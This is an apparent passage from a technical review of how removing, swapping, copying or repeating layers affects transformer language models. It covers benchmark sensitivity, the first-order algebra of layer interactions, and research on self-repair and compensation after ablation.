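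MMLU scores stayed almost flat as the block of removed layers grew, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came with 45–55% of layers removed for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. Without healing, the language-modelling loss jumped at about the same points, but with healing it rose slowly and steadily through the range where MMLU scores collapsed.

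As with the single-layer benchmarks, a model can predict the next token less precisely and still rank a few given answers correctly. It can also choose wrong answers to exam questions while still predicting web text well.

In Llama-2-70B, scores on the GSM8K maths problems fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They thought either the deeper layers matter for reasoning or damage builds up when the model has to write many tokens. They tested this by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its scores held up about as well as when it answered without writing out its reasoning, which favoured the first explanation.

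This test is not conclusive, because writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, so the written steps may have contributed little to its correct answers. The XSum result also points the other way, since writing a summary requires no arithmetic and the pruned 7B model could hardly do it. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate during generation and that larger models resist this better. Llama2-13B kept 17.6 of its 23.5 points on XSum after losing about a quarter of its parameters. Healing could explain part of the difference, because Gromov and colleagues used it and the XSum scores come from models without it.

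Later work on pruning reports the same division between kinds of test. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models typically keep over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20–25% of their layers, but they don't consistently do so on tasks such as GSM8K. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) finds that removing even a few layers can destroy the accuracy that models gain by writing longer chains of reasoning, while scores on knowledge tests stay stable. The pruned models checked their own work less often and got stuck in loops, and a small amount of fine-tuning did little to help.

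### Single layers that mathematics depends on

Removing even one layer can make a model much worse at written mathematics. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer in turn from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the base version of each model and three versions that had received different further training. The worst losses on two mathematics benchmarks came at layer 23 in Qwen and at layers 15 and 18 in Llama, and these layers stayed critical after the further training. Removing any one of them cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30%.

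Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, which it needs for mathematics. A curve of top-1 agreement on ordinary text might therefore show nothing unusual at that layer. None of the tests Lad and colleagues ran would reveal such a dependence, because none of their benchmarks requires a written solution.

Nepal and colleagues' results show that mathematical reasoning depends on specific layers, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that it takes place in those layers. Suppose a solution needs eight correct steps. If the intact model gets each step right 98% of the time, it solves 85% of problems. If removing a layer reduces this to 85% per step, it solves 27%. A moderate loss of accuracy per step therefore causes a large drop in the final score, while a question with a short answer shows only the moderate loss. This compounding could exaggerate the difference between mathematics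 and TriviaQA, but it doesn't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers. A fairer comparison would use a non-mathematical task with equally long answers in which every step has to be right.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same MMLU questions but scored them in different ways. When they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially. The questions require the same knowledge in both cases, so the scoring method alone can change which layers appear important.

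When answers are generated, though, a model that knows the answer but writes it in an unexpected form gets no credit, so part of a drop in score may come from formatting. Song and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the flat curve that Gromov and colleagues found for written MMLU reasoning. The two studies used different models, and only Gromov and colleagues healed theirs, so comparing the results doesn't show what caused the difference.

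On HellaSwag, removing one layer and removing many at once can give different results. Song and colleagues found negligible changes, and sometimes slight gains, when they removed middle or later layers of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. Gromov and colleagues found that removing a block of any size from Llama-2-70B lowered the score, even after healing. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama2-7B, its score fell by 18 points. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so these losses also show that some multiple-choice tests are more sensitive to layer removal than MMLU.

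The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning happens in the deepest layers. Nepal and colleagues found that Llama's critical layers lie near the middle of its 32. Song and colleagues found large GSM8K losses in Qwen3-8B at layers 6, 23 and 35, but layer 35 is the last one if the count starts at 0, and a faulty last layer can spoil any kind of output. Csordás and colleagues found no signs that Llama 3.1 models use more depth for harder problems. The sensitivity of layers to earlier layers didn't seem to change with the difficulty of a maths problem or the number of steps in a question.

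### Neighbouring layers and spread-out layers

The position of the missing layers can matter as much as their number. Goel and colleagues tested this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with 32 layers. Such a model starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over a series of steps, rather than predicting one token after another. They ranked the layers by how similar each layer's output was to its input, then skipped those with the highest similarity, either with or without a ban on skipping neighbouring layers. They also tried skipping evenly spaced layers and randomly chosen ones. The figures are the share of the intact model's score that remained on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs.

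| Selection of layers | GSM8K, 6 skipped | GSM8K, 8 skipped | HumanEval, 6 skipped | HumanEval, 8 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, no neighbours | 94% | 94% | 83% | 60% |
| Most similar, neighbours allowed | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Evenly spaced | 87% | 71% | 55% | 30% |
| Random | 77% | 62% | 36% | 21% |

With eight layers removed, the result on GSM8K was 94% when removing adjacent layers was banned and 40% when it was allowed. With six removed, the ban made no difference. Goel and colleagues call skipping consecutive layers catastrophic, but their six-layer result limits this claim to larger removals. Gromov and colleagues also removed long contiguous blocks from other models without losing much on MMLU.

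The comparison doesn't isolate adjacency either, because banning neighbours also changes which layers the procedure selects. Spacing alone isn't enough, because the evenly spaced selection, which skips every fourth layer and so never removes two neighbours, kept only 71%. A cleaner test would compare pairs of adjacent layers with pairs of distant layers that do equal damage when removed individually.

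LLaDA was far more robust to these removals than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept only 6% of its GSM8K score when six layers were removed. Goel and colleagues attribute this difference to diffusion training. Dream-7B, a Qwen2.5 model later given diffusion training, was generally much less robust than LLaDA, so they conclude that a model's original training has lasting effects. But LLaDA is the only model in the study trained with diffusion from the start, and it differs from Qwen in more than its training objective.

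### Sweeping every block

Researchers can test every contiguous block of layers instead of relying on a similarity score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, whose 36 layers form 666 such blocks. They either removed a block or ran it twice in succession, then measured accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer choices.

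Accuracy collapsed when a block combined layers from before and after layer 6 (counting from 0), whether the model skipped the block or repeated it. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. These two boundaries matched a separate measurement of how similar the layers' provisional token distributions were. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reported harm from a different intervention, replacing layers with copies. However, looping the middle layers of Llama2-7B two or three times did not improve on the intact model, so the gain from repetition may be specific to certain models or blocks.

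Westerhoff and colleagues describe their sweep as correlational and limited to one model and one benchmark. The best score among 666 blocks will also be partly luck, so it needs to be confirmed on new questions. The boundary at layer 25 seems to depend on the task, because Song and colleagues found that some later layers in the same model are essential for GSM8K.

A higher score after repeating layers doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues also re-examined a method that chooses which layers to skip or repeat separately for each question. In the original setup, the method's gain came from correcting the format of the answers, and a single combination used for every question did so more effectively. They found many combinations that turned a wrong answer into a right one, but undoing just one skip or repeat usually brought the error back, so the effect of each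 change depended on the others.

### Matching the conclusion to the test

The result of removing a set of layers applies to that set, the task tested and the scoring method used. Generalizing across any of these requires a test that varies it.

| Conclusion | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One layer matters little for next-token prediction | that layer alone | KL divergence and top-1 agreement on ordinary text |
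| Several layers are redundant | exactly those layers, all together | loss, plus each task the claim covers |
| Layers are interchangeable | copies in place of the originals, compared with the intact model | several tasks, each reported separately |
| Order doesn't matter | reversed and shuffled windows, compared with deletion | written mathematics as well as multiple choice |
| A layer is needed for reasoning | the layer alone, then together with others | the same questions scored by likelihood and by written answer, plus a non-reasoning task of similar length |
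| A shortened model is fit for use | the final set of layers, after any healing | the intended task, in the form in which people will use it |

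## Why a swap can be harmless when the layers do different work

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, reversing the middle layers did less damage than skipping them, while replacing them with copies of one layer did more damage than skipping them. Both results can hold because the order of layers need not matter even when they are too different for one to replace another, as the algebra of just two layers shows.

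### Two layers, to first order

Let $f$ and $g$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers, as functions of the stream that enters them, and let $x$ be the stream before both. Because attention combines positions, $x$ stands for the vectors at all positions together. The intact model produces

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

Deleting $f$ leaves $x + g(x)$. Swapping the layers gives $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$. Subtracting each from the intact result gives the exact errors:

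$$\text{deletion of } f: \quad f(x) + [\,g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\,]$$

$$\text{swap:} \quad [\,g(x+f(x)) - g(x)\,] - [\,f(x+g(x)) - f(x)\,]$$

Each bracket is the change in one layer's update when the other layer runs first. Deletion loses all of $f(x)$, while in the swap $f(x)$ cancels and only the brackets remain.

When the updates are small, a Jacobian approximates each bracket. The Jacobian $J_g$ is a matrix of slopes, which says how fast each number in $g$'s update changes as each number in the stream changes. Multiplying it by $f$ gives roughly the effect of $f$'s update on $g$. With everything evaluated at $x$:

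| Intervention | Error to first order |
|---|---|
| Deletion of $f$ | $f + J_g f$ |
| Swap of $f$ and $g$ | $J_g f - J_f g$ |
| Replacement of $f$ by a copy of $g$ | $(f - g) + J_g(f - g)$ |

A swap therefore changes the output little when neither layer uses what the other added, whether or not their functions are alike. It also changes the output little when the two terms cancel, as they do when $f$ and $g$ are the same function. So if a swap is harmless, the layers could be independent or identical. Replacement distinguishes these cases because its error depends on the difference between $f$ and $g$.

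The size of the updates also matters. If both layers' updates shrink to a tenth, the deletion error shrinks to about a tenth, but the swap error shrinks to about a hundredth because each of its terms contains both layers. A model that makes many small updates will therefore tend to tolerate swaps better than deletions, even if its layers use each other's output. This scaling could also explain the milder effect of swaps, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign that some operations commute.

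The formulas describe the stream just after the two layers, but later layers and the output map can shrink or enlarge the error before it reaches the prediction. The approximation also fails when an update is large relative to the stream.

### An example with four numbers

In an invented example, a stream holds four numbers, (2, 2, 0, 0). Layer $f$ adds half of the first number to the third. In one version, layer $g$ adds half of the second number to the fourth. In the other, $g$ adds half of the third number, which $f$ has just changed, to the fourth.

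| Order of execution | $g$ uses the second number | $g$ uses the third number |
|---|---|---|
| $f$, then $g$ (as trained) | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 0.5) |
| $g$, then $f$ (swap) | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1, 0) |
| $g$ only (deletion of $f$) | (2, 2, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| $g$ twice (copy in place of $f$) | (2, 2, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |

When $g$ uses the second number, the two updates are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the layers makes no difference even though their updates change different numbers, but deleting $f$ loses the third number. When $g$ uses the third number, swapping the layers loses the 0.5 that depended on $f$, and deleting $f$ loses both that 0.5 and $f$'s own contribution.

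### Why copies can be worse than gaps

If we ignore the Jacobian terms, deleting $f$ gives an error of $f$, and replacing it with a copy of $g$ gives an error of $f - g$. If the two updates are equally long and their cosine similarity is $c$, the copy's error is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ times as long as $f$. Replacing $f$ therefore gives a smaller error than deleting it only if $c$ exceeds 0.5.

The difference grows with the number of copies. Suppose that nine layers each add an update of length 1, all at right angles, and that these updates stay fixed. Deleting all nine layers gives an error of length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Replacing them with nine copies of one layer adds 9 units in one direction, where the intact model adds 1, and nothing in the other eight directions, so the error is $\sqrt{8^2 + 8} \approx 8.5$. With nine layers, copying gives a smaller error than deletion only if the average cosine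 similarity between updates is above about 0.44.

In a real model, the updates don't stay fixed, because each copy receives a stream that the previous copies have already changed. The numbers only illustrate how a model could still work with layers reversed, perform worse with layers missing and fail with layers copied, because its layers add different things.

### Paths or refinements

Two explanations of this tolerance come from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, treated a residual network as a collection of paths. Information can go through each block or around it by the skip connection, so $n$ blocks create $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. A network without skip connections has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

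In the main experiment, the residual network had 54 blocks. Deleting any one of them made no noticeable difference, except for the few that reduce the resolution of the image. Deleting ten raised the error rate from 6% to about 20%. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks or swapped more randomly chosen pairs. They compared this with an ensemble, a group of models whose averaged prediction gets gradually worse as members are removed.

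Counting paths also suggests why swapping neighbouring blocks does less harm than deleting one. A swap alters only the paths that go through both blocks, which are a quarter of the total. The advantage is larger for short paths. A path through 10 of the 54 blocks has a 19% chance of using a given block but only a 3% chance of using both blocks of a given pair. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal came through short paths, of 5 to 17 blocks.

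However, the paths aren't separate models. Each block receives the sum of everything before it, and applying a nonlinear function to a sum isn't the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. The number of paths therefore doesn't measure how much each one contributes. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error rate of 6.42%, against 6.37–6.61% for 110-layer networks of the same size. A shallow, wide network can thus match the error rate of a deep one, but the deep one may still work differently.

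Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, objected that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a block can work properly when its input changes. They proposed that successive blocks estimate the same features, with the first giving a rough estimate and the others refining it. If a block is missing, the next one still receives an estimate of those features, but a less accurate one. The order of the blocks matters only to the extent that the learned refinements build on one another. Lad and colleagues trace the iterative inference hypothesis to this work and to a 2017 paper by Stanisław Jastrzębski and others.

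Greff and colleagues made the idea precise by requiring that each estimate be right on average. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$ and $A_i$ is its final value, then over all inputs

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

It follows that every block's update averages zero. In a network like that, zero ablation and mean ablation would be the same intervention.

They tested the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network, whose blocks form four groups separated by changes in the size of the representation. The average error was close to zero in three of the groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weak evidence for refinement, because the difference between $A_i$ and $a_i^k$ is the sum of the remaining updates, which loses one term after each block. Blocks that added unrelated features with an average of zero would also pass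 the test.

Greff and colleagues call these groups "stages" and expect the level of abstraction to change between them. A transformer's vectors keep the same length throughout, so its architecture doesn't show where one stage ends and the next begins, and researchers have to identify any stages by measurement.

| | Many paths | Repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | mild, because half the paths remain | mild, because the next layer gets a rougher version of the same features |
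| Swap of neighbours | milder, because only paths through both layers change | mild, unless refinements build on one another |
| Copy in place of a neighbour | costly if the layers contribute different things | mild if neighbours do much the same refinement |

The predictions for copies are inferences from the two views, and neither paper tests them. Both views predict mild damage from deletions and swaps, so those results can't show which is right. Lad and colleagues lean towards the paths view when they explain why language models are robust, suggesting that training builds shallow sub-networks that can work in parallel.

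### Copies against swaps in language models

In the single-author preprint *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) directly compared replacing layers with swapping them. For each pair of layers, Garcia copied each layer into the other's place and took the larger of the two average KL divergences as the replacement distance. The swap distance, which Garcia calls interchange, is the average KL divergence after the two layers trade places. Both distances are in nats. Taking the larger value gives a higher replacement distance than averaging the two directions would, by about 50% for neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B.

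Garcia measured replacement for all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12 (counting from 0). It was lowest for layers 4 and 5, at 0.036. Garcia says that swaps and replacements agree in GPT-2 but doesn't list the swap values. Some of the replacement values are also contradictory. The average over both directions for layers 4 and 5 is given as 0.001, but the larger of the two values, 0.036, can't exceed twice their average. And 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs supposedly fall below 0.10 while every pair that includes the last layer exceeds 2.0, which can't both be true of the last two layers. The ranking of pairs is probably more reliable than the distances.

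Even for the most replaceable pair of layers, replacing one with a copy of the other was little or no better than deleting it. The intact model's perplexity was 19.19. Deleting layer 5 raised it to 20.17, and replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised it to 20.45. Deleting layer 4 raised it to 20.26, and replacing layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 raised it to 20.25. Garcia also tried using the average of the two layers' weights in both positions, which raised the KL divergence to 1.85. Layers can behave alike with very different weights, partly because reordering an MLP's neurons doesn't change its output.

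The two larger models in the study differ sharply:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 102, up to three layers apart | 31, neighbours only |
| Lowest replacement distance | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest swap distance | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Pairs with replacement below 0.10 | 0 | 27 |
| Pairs with swap below 0.10 | 18 | 31 |
| Perplexity increase with three layers removed, chosen by swap distance | 10% | 40% |
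| The same, chosen by replacement distance | 48% | 39% |

Some middle layers of Qwen3-8B resemble the example in which $f$ and $g$ use different numbers. Layers 25 and 26 had a swap distance of 0.056 but a replacement distance of 0.334, so their order mattered much less than having both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap distance was also smaller than the replacement distance for every pair, but most replacement distances were small too. Its neighbouring layers may do similar work, or each may add little to the prediction. Garcia used more and longer prompts for Qwen, so the ratio of swap to replacement distance within each model is more informative than the difference between the models.

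The Llama result needs checking because the 31 pairs include the first two layers. A KL divergence below 0.10 would be a mild effect, but Lad and colleagues found that swapping the first two layers was catastrophic in every model they tested.

The 10% pruning figure for Qwen comes from a selection confined to layers 15 to 21. Spreading the removals out gave 15%, which is still far below 48%. A low swap distance is not enough to call a layer redundant, because pruning deletes the layer, and the main term of the deletion error, $f$ itself, doesn't appear in the formula for a swap. Across pairs in the same model, replacement distance tracked the damage from removing a layer more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.62 for swap distance.

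### Distance, training and sensitivity

The advantage of swaps over replacements disappears as the layers get further apart. In Qwen3-8B, the average ratio of swap distance to replacement distance rose from below 0.5 for neighbours to nearly 1 for layers three apart. Part of the reason is that swapping more distant layers changes the order of more pairs. Swapping neighbours reverses one pair, but swapping A and D in A-B-C-D gives D-B-C-A, which reverses five of the six pairs. In two 152-million-parameter models that Garcia trained from scratch, swap distance typically exceeded replacement distance for layers three apart, which contradicts the paper's general statement that it never did.

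Garcia also followed two Pythia models through training. In the 410M model, replacement distance for neighbouring layers exceeded swap distance by an average of 0.035 before training and 0.263 at the end. In the 1.4B model, the average difference rose from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. A few pairs account for much of that final average, since the median difference was only 0.067 and the largest was 2.36.

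Garcia concludes that training creates the gap by making layers specialize. The absolute difference is weak support for this, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly, so hardly any intervention can change its predictions much. As predictions become more definite, both distances can grow, which increases the difference between them even if their ratio stays the same. In two 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the average ratio moved towards 1 between 5,000 and 30,000 training steps, from 0.38 to 0.82 in one and from 0.46 to 0.68 in the other. These small models don't establish what happens in Pythia, particularly as the averages include distant pairs, but they show that the result depends on whether the distances are compared by difference or by ratio.

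For every layer, Garcia also estimated the largest factor by which the layer's update can multiply a small change in its input. This factor limits how large the Jacobian terms $J_g f$ and $J_f g$ can get.

| | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.7 | 0.75 (layer 20) | 2.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 15.0 | 1.05 (layer 12) | 12.3 |

These values fit the damage that Lad and colleagues saw at both ends of the network. The first layer is extremely sensitive to its input in both models. The last layer is much more sensitive in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2 Medium, and it was the GPT-2 models that tolerated a swap of the last two layers. The match is only suggestive, because the factor describes a change in the worst possible direction, and the other layer's update may point in a different one.

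### What swapped layers add to the stream

KL divergence measures damage at the output. Lad and colleagues also looked at the updates themselves in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, separately for attention and MLP sublayers. They compared the following vectors by cosine similarity:

- Self-similarity compares what a sublayer adds after the swap with what it adds in its normal position.
- Index similarity compares what it adds after the swap with what the sublayer normally in that position adds.
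- Adjacent similarity compares what neighbouring sublayers add in the intact model.

Self-similarity comes close to measuring the bracketed terms in the exact formula. For a delayed layer, it compares $f(x + g(x))$ with $f(x)$, so a value near 1 means that running $g$ first barely changed the direction of $f$'s update. Self-similarity was generally high in both models, but a cosine of 0.9 still allows a perpendicular error of 44% of the vector's length, and cosine similarity ignores changes in length. A large constant part of the update would also raise the score.

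For MLPs in the second half of both models, self-similarity stayed high while the other two measures fell towards zero. Each MLP added much the same thing wherever it ran, and little like what its neighbours added. When layers follow this pattern, swapping them is harmless even though they do different work. Csordás and colleagues found a similar independence among the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

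In the region that Lad and colleagues assign to feature engineering, index similarity was the highest of the three measures for MLPs. When an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to its predecessor's usual output than to its own; that is, $g(x)$ resembled $f(x)$ more than it resembled $g(x + f(x))$. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence for iterative inference, and it is what we would expect if both layers correct the same error and the second normally handles what the first has left. If two layers respond similarly to changes in the stream, $J_g f$ and $J_f g$ partly cancel. Swaps could then do little harm in the first half of a model because neighbouring layers are alike, and in the second half because they are independent.

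Lad and colleagues interpret the change about halfway through the model as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. The attention sublayers complicate this interpretation because they behave differently in the two models. In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, their outputs became unrelated to those of neighbouring attention sublayers and more dependent on position. In GPT-2 XL, neighbouring attention sublayers became more alike. Lad and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of layers, but GPT-2's training with dropout could also be the reason.

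## Telling a small contribution from later compensation

When deleting a middle layer barely changes a model's predictions, the layer may have added very little to the residual stream. Or it may have added a large vector that barely affects the later layers or the output map. It may also have done something important, and later layers offset the loss by changing their updates. The deletion curve looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes further measurements.

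### Direct and total effect

Researchers look for compensation by comparing two versions of the same deletion. The total effect is the change in the output when they remove an update and let later updates change in response, as in an ordinary deletion. The direct effect is the change in the output when they remove the update but hold all other updates at the values they had in the intact model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took both definitions from the statistical study of cause and effect in *The Hydra Effect*.

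In the notation used so far, deleting layer $\ell$ turns each later update $u_k$ into $u_k'$, and the final stream becomes

$$h_L' = h_L - u_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell}(u_k' - u_k)$$

Let $w$ be one token's column of the unembedding matrix, and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the final normalization divides the stream. Leaving aside the constants in the normalization, the token's logit is $h_L \cdot w/\sigma$, and the deletion changes it by

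$$\Delta\text{logit} = \underbrace{-\frac{u_\ell\cdot w}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k>\ell}(u_k'-u_k)\cdot w}_{\text{later layers}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{\sigma'}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)h_L'\cdot w}_{\text{rescaling}}$$

where $\sigma'$ is the divisor after the deletion. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total change minus the direct effect, which here is the sum of the last two terms. In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3.

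The table shows three invented layers whose deletion costs the correct token the same 0.2.

| Layer | Length of update relative to stream | Direct effect | Later layers | Rescaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds little | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Adds much that goes unused | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Later layers offset the loss | 0.50 | −2.0 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

A layer with a small direct effect can still be important. In the model McGrath and colleagues tested, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because later layers used their outputs. Comparing the two effects therefore reveals compensation mainly in layers that contribute directly to the model's output.

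A total effect of zero can arise in two ways, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the earlier component's contribution and $f$ the later one's. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is zero whether or not $x$ is present. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x$ is present and supplies the missing value when $x$ is removed. The earlier component contributes nothing on balance in erasure, but in self-repair it contributes a value that the later component can replace.

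### The Hydra effect and the final rescaling

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top token. When they ablated an attention sublayer, a later attention sublayer often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP sublayers normally lowered the top token's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation of an attention sublayer that promoted that token.

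In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper also reports that, at layer 23, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. This means the response at that layer was highly predictable, not that it restored 92% of the loss, and compensation was still incomplete.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout. Earlier research had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, and Lad and colleagues offer it as one reason GPT-2 models are robust. Compensation can develop without dropout, though dropout may still strengthen it.

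Rushing and Nanda moved from factual prompts to ordinary text from the Pile, and from whole sublayers to single attention heads. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes overcompensating for the removed head. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of removal.

They also found that some of the repair involves no change in any later layer. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If nothing else changes and the head's original contribution is $c$,

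$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,c$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the contribution removed is 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% shorter stream offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda put the share due to rescaling at about 30%, but they define that share inconsistently. They list it as a share of self-repair in their key findings, but they measured rescaling as a fraction of the head's direct effect, with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

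The size of this effect depends on what replaces the missing output. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the residual stream became shorter on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation, so rescaling may have made some of their layers look more dispensable. Removing a whole layer can also lengthen the stream, which shrinks the logits, if the layer's update points strongly enough against the stream. Csordás and colleagues found updates that point against the stream in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

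### Opposition that exists before the deletion

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of what looks like a reaction to damage is already present in the intact model. The study compared neighbouring layers' updates on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, with a cosine similarity typically between −0.15 and −0.3 between the two updates. Doubling the earlier layer's update in the next layer's input strengthened this opposition. Removing the update weakened it, and in some early layers the next layer instead pushed in the direction of the missing update.

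They then calculated the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that appeared in the formulas for swaps. Along many of the strongest directions in the earlier update, the slope was about −1, so the next layer removes about as much as the earlier layer added. To first order, deleting layer $f$ before layer $g$ causes an error of $f + J_g f$. Where the slope is −1, the two terms cancel, so deleting a layer can cause little error even when its update is large. The cancellation is only partial in practice. Other directions had slopes near +0.5, and these slopes don't capture how a change in one direction affects the others.

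Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi models. But GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models in the single-layer experiments, so something else must explain GPT-2's robustness.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the stronger claim that self-repair in general occurs because ablating a component also removes opposition to it that was already present. Rushing and Nanda had already described neurons that work this way. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction. This lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

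To test the claim, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the true/false signal in these neurons in steps and measured the contribution of later components. If a component is a backup that switches on only after a loss, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed nearly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these 68 components worked against the neurons. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well.

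In the same setup, setting a neuron to zero isn't the same as removing its signal. Suppose its activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero pushes a true statement past the value for "false" and makes a false statement's signal twice as strong as normal.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. This doesn't refute the earlier 30% figure, because they mostly replaced one natural activation with another, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. They also studied only one task at one answer position, and chose components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth.

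Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensation differently, as dormant backups that take over. They mainly study GPT-2 Small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to write "Mary", but removing them reduced that name's 2.57-logit lead over "John" by only 0.28 logits. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times the damage of the individual effects combined.

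Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore scored each head by how much its ablation effect grew after they removed the three main heads. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they removed the main heads and froze the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, the lead fell sharply, so the change in those heads caused much of the repair.

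Ahmad and colleagues studied the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the main heads. The two accounts differ on whether the later heads were idle or already pushing the other way. That difference determines whether a harmless deletion in a deletion curve means that the layer's net contribution was small or that something else can do its work. Varying the signal in small steps can settle the question, but freezing the later components can't, because it blocks the repair in both cases.

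These experiments concern heads and neurons, and whole layers need their own tests. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. It compares performance just after a skipped, repeated or swapped layer with performance at the end of the model. Some losses disappeared by the end, but in TabPFN(2.5), damage from changing early layers typically didn't. The same comparison in a language model would need the logit lens, which can give misleading results for middle layers.

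Csordás and colleagues instead skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Layers in the second half added less relative to the residual stream. Skipping one hardly changed later updates, but it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. If later updates barely change, they can't be offsetting much of the skipped layer's contribution. Csordás and colleagues used only ten maths problems and recorded the largest change at any position.

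### How deletion curves change during training

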